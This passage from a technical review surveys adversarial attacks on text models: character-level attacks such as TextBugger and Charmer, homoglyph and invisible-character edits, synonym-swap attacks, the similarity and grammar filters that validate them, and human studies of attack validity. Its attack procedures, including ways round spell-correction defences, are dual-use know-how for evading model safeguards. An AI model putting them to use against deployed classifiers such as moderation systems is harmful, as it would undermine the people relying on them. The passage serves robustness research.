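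In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect on five families of tokenizer. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained four models in the same way to judge how similar sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced at random, the three models that use word pieces kept 49% to 55% of their original score, while the fourth, which reads one character at a time, kept 70%. Deleting words affected all four about equally, which suggests that the tokenizer causes much of the damage from character edits. But when a word edit and a character edit changed equally many tokens, the word edit moved the model's internal representation about three times as far, so the tokenizer does not explain everything.

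### TextBugger and Charmer

*TextBugger* (2018) introduced an attack that needs only the model's confidence scores. It first classifies each sentence separately, drops those whose label differs from that of the whole text, and starts with the one the model is most confident about. Within a sentence, it ranks the words by how far the confidence falls when each is removed, as TextFooler does. For each word in turn, it then creates five variants:

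- a space inside the word ("aw ful")
- a missing inner letter ("folish")
- two swapped inner letters ("fooilsh")
- a look-alike character or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish")
- a different word with a similar embedding ("silly" for "foolish")

The attack keeps the variant that lowers the model's confidence most and continues until the predicted label changes. It fails if the new text's similarity to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, falls below 0.8.

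On IMDB film reviews, TextBugger succeeded on every text tested against Microsoft's and Amazon's sentiment services of the time. Against Google's, it succeeded on 70.1% and changed 1.9% of the words. The choice of edits matters, since random changes to 10% of the words succeeded on at most 2.7% of reviews in tests on models the researchers trained themselves.

TextBugger picks the letter to delete or swap at random. Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced, searches for the best position and the best symbol. Unlike HotFlip, it needs no gradients. It treats a 50-character text as 101 positions, namely the 50 characters and the 51 gaps around them, and then works in rounds:

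1. It puts a space in each position in turn, or deletes the character if it is already a space, and measures the effect on the model's loss. The loss is the confidence in the strongest wrong label minus the confidence in the correct one.
2. It keeps the 20 positions where the loss was highest.
3. At each of these, it tries all 27 symbols and a deletion, and keeps the text with the highest loss.
4. If the model still predicts the correct label, it starts another round from the new text, up to a limit of 10 edits (20 for longer news texts).

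With the 27-symbol alphabet, a round takes 101 + 20 × 28 = 661 queries. Trying every option at every position would take 101 × 28 = 2,828 queries, slightly more than the 2,678 distinct strings because some options produce the same text. Charmer's search is greedy, but it ranks the positions again after every edit, so the ranking reflects how earlier edits changed the model's response.

On single-sentence film reviews, Charmer succeeded more often than the older attacks and with far fewer edits:

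| Attack | Success on BERT | Average edits | Success on Llama 2 7B | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 95.5% | 2.6 |

For Llama 2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a faster version of Charmer that edits only the best position in each round. Against BERT, a single edit was enough for 64% of the reviews. Charmer's lead over TextBugger comes partly from its looser rules, since it has no similarity filter and its alphabet contains every character in the dataset, including punctuation.

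### Look-alike and invisible characters

*WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, describes two kinds of edit that change the character codes a model receives without visibly changing the text. One replaces a letter with a homoglyph, a look-alike character that has a different code, such as the Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin "e". The other inserts a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen.

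Edits that use look-alike or invisible characters easily meet the requirement to preserve meaning for anyone reading the text on a screen. Whether they belong in the perturbation set depends on how the system processes text before passing it to the model. If it first converts look-alikes to standard letters and strips invisible characters, a test that includes these edits measures a threat the system doesn't face. Each extra symbol also adds 101 strings to the set for a 50-character text when one edit is allowed.

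Readers spot cruder look-alike characters more easily. In a reader study for *TextBugger*, people often noticed a zero in place of an "o" but rarely noticed a one in place of an "l".

### When a typo makes another word

Character attacks rely on readers' ability to repair typos. In the same study, paid workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. This is good evidence that TextBugger's edits, most of which keep a word's first and last letters, preserve the label. It doesn't show that every string within a few edits of the original keeps its label, because a one-letter edit can produce a different word.

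Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Robustness in Both Domains* with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared embedding space. Image generators use CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. When allowed any two edits to a caption, Charmer changed a grizzly "bear" into a "beer", a "stop" sign into a "shop" sign and "bananas" into "bandanas". The image generator correctly drew what the new captions described.

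To exclude such cases, they forbade edits that create a new English word, a rule taken from earlier work on image generators. Their code counts the dictionary words before and after each edit and accepts the edit only if the count falls. Changing "bear" to "beer" fails because the count stays the same, while changing it to "bexr" passes.

The check can wrongly accept or reject an edit. It accepted "grads" for "grass" because the dictionary did not contain "grads". It would also accept deleting the space in "he is now here", which gives "he is nowhere", because two words become one. It rejects some harmless typos, such as "thank you for you help", because the missing "r" leaves a real word. The rule also depends on the language. Korean combines its letters into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes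 typos that form another valid word from typos that leave a stray letter outside its block, and an English word list cannot detect either kind.

The rule made a large difference when Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder to resist typos. Their method, LEAF, searches for a harmful edit to each training caption by trying 50 random positions, then 50 random characters at the most harmful position. It then adjusts the encoder so that the edited caption gets nearly the same embedding as the original. Without the rule, this training can teach the encoder to treat "beer" and "bear" as synonyms.

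The starting model, a version of CLIP with a robust image encoder, classified 74.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 72.6% after training with the rule and to 65.5% after training without it. Training without the rule also moved the embeddings of different object names closer together. On text under attack, the encoder trained without the rule was more accurate, at 66.3% against 63.2%. Some of that apparent advantage may be over-robustness, since the encoder had learned to ignore important differences between words.

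The main results compare the original CLIP model with one whose text and image encoders are both robust:

| Test | No-new-word rule in the attack | Edits | Original CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, accuracy | no | 0 | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| News topics, accuracy | no | 1 | 44.7% | 63.2% |
| Finding the image for a caption | yes | 0 | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| Finding the image for a caption | yes | 1 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
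| Finding the image for a caption | yes | 2 | 30.7% | 40.2% |

Replacing only the text encoder raised accuracy on attacked news texts to 60.1%, so it accounts for most of that gain. Leaving the rule out of the news test is defensible because changing one word rarely moves an article from sport to business, but a single noun in a caption can determine which image is correct. The right rule therefore depends on the task, and the two halves of the table measure robustness to different sets of edits.

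### Typos in current language models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested newer models with random typos. They changed one character or swapped two in 10% of the words, and averaged accuracy over four sets of questions on reading comprehension, everyday physical tasks, likely continuations of a text and school mathematics.

| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
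|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Extended reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos. In the open models, fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect, so the added length is not the problem. The typos were random, so searching the same edits for the most damaging ones could lower the figures further.

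But the mathematics results overstate the models' weakness to typos. Some typos change the correct answer, as when swapping the digits of "12 eggs" gives "21 eggs", although Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving meaning. The test then marks a model wrong even if it solves the altered problem correctly. In a sample of questions that four open models had originally answered correctly, swaps that hit a number led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. Altered numbers cannot explain the losses on other kinds of questions. For example, neighbouring-key typos reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 89.2% to 72.5% on questions about everyday physical tasks.

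The effect also varies with the test. *LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, fell steadily as typos increased, but found no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. *LANTERN* attributes this to the specialist knowledge that GPQA requires. Another likely reason is that the small models it tested already scored so low on GPQA that their accuracy could not fall much further.

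### Does spelling correction remove the threat?

Correcting typos with software before the text reaches the model works fairly well against an attack that ignores the correction. *TextBugger* reports that after a Microsoft spelling checker processed the altered IMDB reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which contain no spelling errors.

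An attacker who knows about the correction can look for edits that survive it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against two defended versions of BERT. One has a trained typo corrector in front of it. The other uses a robust encoding, which gives similarly spelled words the same code. Earlier tests of these defences had limited the attack in five ways: it could not change a word's first letter, its last letter, any word under four letters, or the same word twice, and it could use only lower-case English letters. Removing these limits changed the result completely:

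| Limits on the attack | Success against typo corrector | Success against robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| All except the last-letter rule | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| All except the first-letter rule | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| All except the lower-case rule | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The five limits are meant to keep every word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a review can lose one word and still be clearly negative. That is often true, but they checked similarity with a sentence encoder rather than with readers, so some of the successes in the bottom row may be invalid. Still, the robust encoding's 1.0% depends on attackers never inserting a space or a punctuation mark, which is hard to justify for a spam filter or a moderation system.

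Correction also lowers accuracy on text without typos. The undefended BERT classified 92.4% of the clean reviews correctly, compared with 88.5% with the corrector and 83.9% with the robust encoding. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns robots that follow written instructions, notes that a corrector can replace a rare but valid object name with a more common word. A corrector can also miss words that mix letters with digits or punctuation.

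For language models that answer questions, Zhu and colleagues found that correcting the text gave no dependable benefit. With Llama 3.1 8B, spelling correction recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos in reading comprehension, but made the losses from swapped letters worse. These effects were small, as each test had 100 questions and correction changed the number of right answers by between one and four. Asking the model to repair the text itself cut reading-comprehension accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote passages that the questions depended on. No corrector can detect a swap that leaves plausible text, such as "12 eggs" becoming "21 eggs".

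Training on attacked texts is an alternative to correcting them. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's edits, the success rate of single-edit attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. TextFooler's word swaps succeeded 95.2% of the time both before and after this training. Training on word swaps, instead of Charmer's edits, reduced TextFooler's success rate to 71.4% but gave no protection against typos.

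## Automatic checks of meaning and grammar

A word-swapping attack can try hundreds of changed versions of one review, too many for anyone to read while it runs, so software has to check which versions are acceptable. Most attacks rely on similarity scores, some add a grammar checker, and newer ones use a language model to check whether two texts mean the same thing.

### What each filter compares

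Because PWWS has no filter for meaning or grammar, it can replace "recommend" in Chiang and Lee's example review, "I highly recommend it", with "commend", which keeps the meaning, or with "urge" or "advocate", which belong to the wrong sense of "recommend". Another attack might substitute "recommends", which keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. A good filter would accept "commend" and reject the other three.

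A word-embedding filter rejects a swap if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement is below a threshold. It does not use the rest of the sentence, so a swap involving "urge" gets the same score in a film review as in a travel warning.

A sentence-encoder filter compares longer stretches of text. The encoder, often the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), turns each text into one vector, and the filter calculates:

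sim(S, S\*) = (e · e\*) / (‖e‖ ‖e\*‖)

Here e and e\* are the vectors for the original text S and the changed text S\*. The numerator is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The filter accepts the changed text if the result is above a threshold.

Many attacks encode only a 15-word window centered on the swapped word. A filter without a window lets more swaps through, because one new word barely changes the vector for a long text. TextFooler compares each new version with the original, but BAE, an attack that gets its candidates from BERT, compares it with the version before the latest swap, at a threshold of 0.936, so small losses can add up. A cosine of 0.936 corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees. If the encoder is given the same stretch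 of text each time, three swaps could turn the vector by 62 degrees and leave a similarity of only 0.47 to the original.

Even the threshold for a single well-known attack is uncertain. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives TextFooler's sentence-similarity threshold as 0.5, while Chiang and Lee give 0.878. These values allow very different sets of perturbations, so readers can't tell from the attack's name alone which changes a test allowed.

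Some attacks use a grammar checker, such as the open-source LanguageTool, to count the errors in a text, and reject a changed text that has more errors than the original. Other attacks use a language model's probabilities. In Morris's experiments, the attack rejected a new word if GPT-2 gave it a probability more than about seven times lower than that of the word it replaced (a drop of more than 2.0 in log-probability).

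Fluency checks have failures of their own. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, first tried a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences, and found that it rated word salad as very acceptable. They switched to the probability that another language model, XLNet, assigns to the whole sentence s, adjusted for its length |s|:

score = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

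Without the adjustment, long sentences would score badly simply because they contain more words. This score agreed well with readers' ratings of fluency, but a fluent sentence can still mean something different from the original.

### What gets through

Chiang and Lee examined adversarial texts that earlier researchers had generated against a BERT classifier of news topics. They used an automatic tool to identify the sense of each original word, then looked up its replacement in WordNet. The PWWS attack had replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. (For the same replacements, the paper's appendix gives the first two shares as 16.2% and 73.2%.) For example, the attack changed "analyzed his blood", said of a scientist, to "analyzed his lineage",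 and the headline "Company Wins Grant" to "Company profits yield".

The share of swaps labelled as wrong-sense may be somewhat too high. WordNet divides meanings finely, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense can still fit. The automatic tool will also have misidentified some senses. Still, these errors would have to be very common for most of the swaps to count as valid.

The other sources of candidates contain even fewer synonyms. For each word that TextFooler had changed in the news texts, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each source and counted the types:

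| Source of 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Opposite | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

In a headline about a team that sets a launch date, the embedding neighbours of "sets" included "gambling" and "toys". The numbers in the first column could never be large, because many words have only one or two synonyms in a given sense. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words in the last column, so some of them may also be usable. But the filters clearly have to reject most of the words they receive.

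To test the word-embedding filter, Chiang and Lee mixed right-sense synonyms with one type of bad replacement at a time and measured how well the similarity score separated them. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Both change with the threshold, and the area under the precision-recall curve summarises them. A perfect filter scores 1, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for random guessing.

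| Bad replacement | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym in a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other form of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter works well against opposites, which counter-fitting deliberately moved apart, and against unrelated words, but it is poor at catching wrong senses. The last figure is below 0.5 because words like "recommends" tend to be closer to the original than true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore removes "commend" before "recommends".

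To test the sentence encoder, they replaced between one and ten words in each news text, using one type of replacement at a time. With USE and a 15-word window, the average similarity for antonyms stayed close to that for synonyms. Even with random common words, the average was roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores of individual texts overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones, and a newer, highly ranked encoder did no better.

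*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) reports that USE gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that excludes "bad" also excludes "tasty". The paper attributes this to the training of such encoders, which relies heavily on predicting text from its context and so places opposites close together, as happens with ordinary word embeddings.

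Their own encoder, which averages the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, gives "bad" a score of 0.63 and "tasty" 0.95. With this filter, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews was 36.7% after people had checked the meaning, compared with 7.2% with USE. But several of the seven classifiers were trained to recognise sentiment or emotion, one of them on Yelp reviews. "Tasty" is an odd word for a film, and its high score suggests that the encoder mainly measures whether the sentiment is the same. That helps when testing sentiment classifiers, where it comes close to checking that the label is preserved. It would be much less useful for a question whose answer depends on a name or a date.

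The grammar checker LanguageTool also missed most of the errors in Chiang and Lee's test. They started with 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors, then changed the verbs using a rule designed to make every sentence ungrammatical. The rule changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. It reported no error in "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" followed by "and sets a world record".

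These weaknesses affect the finished attacks. The table below compares the embedding candidates, as percentages, with the swaps that remained in successful attacks on the BERT news classifier. TextFooler-Adj, Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, uses LanguageTool and thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences.

| Type of replacement | Embedding candidates | Used by TextFooler | Used by TextFooler-Adj |
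|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 3.4% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Other form of the word | 5.2% | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Anything else | 90.7% | 90.9% | 42.9% |

TextFooler's swaps contain almost the same mix of synonyms and other words as the candidates it chooses from, so its filters and search together did not raise the share of real synonyms. The stricter version, which succeeds far less often, removed many unrelated words but largely replaced them with changes like "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". These changes score high on similarity, and LanguageTool often misses them.

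### Why an attack finds the filter's mistakes

Morris writes the goal of a filtered attack as two conditions that must hold together:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

F is the tested model, S is the similarity score and ε is the threshold. The attack can meet both conditions by finding an error in either F or S. Morris calls texts that exploit errors in S "second-order adversarial examples". In one of them, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". It correctly accepts "Two men are sitting down". When the statement is changed to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly labels it a contradiction. USE gives the two statements a similarity of 0.93, so an attack would record this correct answer as a failure.

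Such cases can dominate the results even if the filter is usually right. Suppose an attack generates 100 texts that keep the original meaning and 1,900 that change it. The filter accepts 90% of the valid texts (90) and 5% of the invalid ones (95), so about 95% of its decisions are correct. If the tested model misclassifies 9 of the accepted valid texts and gives a new label to 57 of the accepted invalid ones, 57 of the attack's 66 apparent successes (86%) are invalid. Filter errors account for a larger share of the apparent successes when the model is more robust. If it misclassified only 3 of the valid texts, 57 of 60 apparent successes (95%) would be invalid.

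A real search strengthens this effect. TextFooler keeps the accepted text that lowers the model's confidence most, rather than a random one, and a word that changes the sentiment will usually lower confidence more than a true synonym would.

Attack texts are also harder to judge than ordinary text, even before any search. Morris measured how often USE gives a higher score to a random pair with the same meaning than to one with different meanings. Guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.827 on pairs of real questions from Quora, but fell to 0.608 on PAWS, a dataset in which sentences with different meanings share most of their words, and to 0.635 on sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in.

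Morris also found evidence that the problem might be limited. An ordinary synonym attack on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as an attack meant to fool the similarity score, and he infers that most adversarial examples may reveal genuine errors in the tested model. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the attack on the similarity score could use only antonyms from WordNet and had to change at least three words, whereas an ordinary attack can benefit from any bad replacement that the filter accepts. Morris also counted every success of the ordinary attack as genuine.

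The same experiments show that a filter's performance on a fixed set of examples does not predict its performance inside an attack. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's embeddings, did better than USE on PAWS and on the swapped sentences. But when Morris ran attacks with each filter on nine combinations of model and dataset, USE did better every time.

### Language models as judges

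A language model can compare both texts in full, using instructions that define what counts as a difference. Sharma and colleagues test equivalence by requiring each question to imply the other, which catches lost details. For example, "two bearded men are sitting" implies "two men are sitting", but not vice versa, so deleting "bearded" fails the test.

This check is too slow for attacks that produce thousands of candidates. For those, Sharma and colleagues used sentence similarity during the search and applied the judge only to the final text. Checking only at the end also keeps the search from favoring texts that the judge wrongly accepts. The rewording attack SECA instead checks equivalence at every step, so a wrongly accepted rewording can become the basis for further changes.

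Tran (2026), in *perturber*, used Llama 3.3 70B to judge edits that no search had selected. Perturber is an IBM tool that makes small changes to prompts, with 68 kinds of edit in 11 families. The judge compared 313 pairs of original and edited texts. It accepted every pair in which the edit changed only the layout, conventions such as the style of quotation marks, or the spaces, quotes and line breaks around the text. It accepted 74% of word-level edits, which include typos and synonyms. On average, it accepted 67% of all edits meant to preserve meaning, compared with 15% of control edits, which changed the content.

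A judge could reach a high acceptance rate by approving any two texts that look alike, so Tran also measured edit distance, which is how much the characters changed. The median was as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the judge had not merely approved near-identical texts. Embedding similarity would have been a poor second check because it tended to agree with the judge, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37 with the judge, which Tran calls "nearly orthogonal" but is a moderate relationship.

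Edit distance can show that a text changed, but not that the judge was right to accept it. In one example, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The low acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. Edits to individual characters scored low, although Tran says a reader recovers the same meaning. He takes the low score as a sign that the judge can tell valid edits from invalid ones, but it could equally mean that the judge rejects valid edits. The test used only six original texts, so even the perfect rates are based on little variety.

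Comparisons with human judgments are more informative, and the results look best on ordinary rewordings. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people agreed with the automatic equivalence check on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs of benchmark questions. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested its judge, a small Qwen model, on 1,379 pairs of ordinary sentences with human similarity ratings. It also lists "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that", which a strict reader would probably reject.

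Agreement seems to be lower on texts from attacks. Two people reviewed 150 of Sharma and colleagues' examples, and their agreement with the judge on equivalence, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.680 and 0.639. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If the judge and a reviewer each accepted 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.66 would mean they agreed on about 89%. Agreement on whether an answer was faithful to the documents was higher, at 0.799 and 0.860, so equivalence was harder for this judge.

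Guo and colleagues used a language model to check the label instead of the meaning. They asked GPT-4o to classify the texts that LBA, their label-only attack, had altered to fool BERT, and also asked whether it fully understood them:

| Texts | Originals, correct label | Altered texts, original label | Altered texts, "fully understood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
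| News topics | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

The attack changed about 14% of the words in both the short film reviews and the news texts, but only the film reviews often stopped matching their original labels. As with typos, changing one word rarely moves a news article to another topic, but it can reverse the sentiment of a short review. Keeping the right label also doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning, since GPT-4o assigned most of the altered news texts the right topic but fully understood fewer than one in six.

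GPT-4o's labels are a more independent check than the other quality scores that Guo and colleagues report, because LBA's search favours texts with high USE similarity, few LanguageTool errors and a high probability under GPT-2. Guo and colleagues use the same three tools to show that LBA's texts are better than those of rival attacks. On short film reviews, LBA's average USE similarity was 0.85, against 0.79 for TextHoaxer, another label-only attack. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's, so the higher similarity did not preserve more labels. LBA did preserve more labels on the other three datasets.

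### When the judge shares the tested model's weaknesses

Relabelling fails completely if the judge is the tested model. Every successful adversarial example is a text that this model labels wrongly, so the judge would reject them all and the model would appear perfectly robust. A closely related judge would reject some valid examples for the same reason. Guo and colleagues also attacked a GPT-4o-mini variant, but they relabelled only texts made to fool BERT, which limits the overlap between the judge and the tested model. Human readers gave the original label to 70.4% of a separate sample of LBA's short reviews, close to GPT-4o's 66.2%.

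A judge that compares meanings can cause a similar bias. If both the tested model and the judge misinterpret an unusual but correct rewording of a question, the model answers wrongly and the judge rejects the rewording as a different question, so the test discards a real failure. If both miss an added "not", the model keeps its old answer and the attack doesn't count as a success. This is over-robustness, which an ordinary attack doesn't measure whichever judge is used. False successes occur when the tested model responds to a change in meaning that the judge misses. A judge with the same weaknesses as the tested model will therefore produce fewer false successes but hide more real failures, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

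Sharma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both as the judge and as one of the tested models, so its verdicts could have been biased towards its own answers. They found that the judge agreed with human reviewers to a similar degree on answers from Gemini and from GPT-5-nano, and concluded that it had no such bias. With 150 reviewed examples spread over many models, attacks and datasets, this check could have detected only a large bias. Running a second judge from another developer on both the accepted and the rejected rewordings would show how many verdicts depend on the choice of judge.

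## Human judgements of adversarial text

Researchers assess automatic filters and judges by how often they agree with people, but people's answers depend heavily on the question. Estimates of the share of TextFooler's successful adversarial texts that are valid range from about 4% to 86%, partly because researchers asked people different questions.

### Four questions for a reader

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes in its test set an altered example from a task in which a model decides whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. The attack changed "influenced" to "infected" in the first question, which now asks which strangers have "infected your life the most", while the second still asks who has had the greatest influence on it. A model that had correctly classified the two questions as equivalent then classified them as different.

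A reader who has to choose the label will probably take "infected" for a mistake and still pick "equivalent", as the annotators did. But someone comparing the new wording with the old may well say that the meaning has changed. The grammar is fine, though the odd word gives readers a good reason to say yes if they are asked whether a computer altered the text.

Whether the model made a mistake depends on the label people give the text. A clumsy sentence with an obvious sentiment still exposes an error if the model gets the sentiment wrong. Whether the text looks suspicious to readers matters when the attacker also has to fool a person, as with a phishing email or a fake news story. Whether the text keeps its original meaning matters most when the task has no fixed set of labels, or when someone claims that the changes are harmless.

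### A survey of 378 readers

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the label that people assign. According to *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), TextFooler's human evaluation had two participants, and most evaluations of other attacks had fewer than ten. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore surveyed 378 adults on nine word-level attacks. The attacks targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on three sets of English reviews (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp).

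Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. For each text, they chose a sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and had to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. They saw these four texts beside the originals only at the end, when they judged whether the attack had added grammar errors or changed the meaning.

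| Attack | Reader gives original label | Reader suspects a computer | Reader sees added grammar errors | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
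| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

The attacks rank differently on grammar than on keeping the original label. CLARE and BAE, which both take their candidates from a BERT-like language model, added the fewest grammar errors but lost the original label most often, because such candidates fit the sentence but can mean the opposite of the original word. Readers saw added errors in half of TextFooler's texts but usually still recognised the sentiment. A tester who asked only about grammar would pick CLARE as the best attack, even though its texts keep their label little more than half the time.

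Readers gave 28.1% of the altered texts a new label, but they also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so not every disagreement is the attack's fault. Let v be the share of altered texts whose correct label is unchanged, and e the rate at which readers err. With two labels, a reader agrees with the original label either by reading an unchanged text correctly or by misreading a changed one:

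agreement = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e

With an agreement of 0.719 and an annotator error rate e of 0.112, v is about 0.78, meaning that about 78% of the altered texts kept their original label. The same correction gives 96% for TextFooler and 57% for BAE. Altered texts are harder to read, so e is probably higher for them. If e were 0.2, v would rise to 0.86.

An average near 50% is ambiguous in another way. Half of BAE's texts may have clearly reversed their sentiment, or nearly all of them may have become so muddled that readers guessed. Telling these cases apart would require several readers per text and a count of how often they agree.

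The suspicion figures probably overstate what readers would notice in ordinary life, because the questionnaire began by explaining that a program had replaced words in some texts, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. Even so, participants who suspected a text found only 45% of its changed words. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", compared with 26% of those they rated "very clear".

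### Does it matter how many words change?

Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts with varying shares of changed words, up to 40% (20% for the two genetic attacks, FGA and IGA). When more words were changed, readers found the texts more suspicious, less clear and further from the original meaning. But the share of changed words had no detectable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

This is plausible, since one badly chosen word can reverse the verdict of a short review while ten harmless ones leave it unchanged. The result is more convincing because FGA and IGA, which preserve the label unusually well, appear only among the lightly changed texts. That should have made label preservation appear to decline as more words changed, even if there was no real decline. Still, a linear correlation test can miss an effect that varies from attack to attack. The sampling also means that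 the overall 71.9% describes heavily edited texts. For TextFooler, 149 of 192 judgements concerned texts with more than 20% of the words changed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues appear to have coded the answers to their grammar question backwards. They report with some surprise that readers found more errors in texts they took for human writing than in texts they thought altered. They also report that BERT-Attack's texts had the fewest errors when readers saw them alone but the most added errors when readers saw them beside the originals, and that texts with more changed words tended to have fewer errors. But the printed question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means no errors. If they counted "yes" as an error, that would explain all three odd results, and the data would not support their conclusion that grammar has nothing to do with suspicion.

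Proficiency in English made little difference to the labels people chose. Native speakers gave the original label to 70.7% of the altered texts, and people with limited working English did so for 72.4%. Proficiency did affect grammar judgements. Native speakers saw added errors in 45.0% of the texts, compared with 31.7% for the least proficient group. It is unknown how far these results apply to other languages, formal writing or texts longer than the survey's 50-word limit.

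### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers of news topics and Yelp reviews, then showed crowd workers single word swaps instead of whole texts. For each attack, workers rated 100 swaps as word pairs without context and another 100 within 11 words of text, with the change highlighted. They rated their agreement that each swap preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

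In context, 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. They estimate the share of such attacks as:

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

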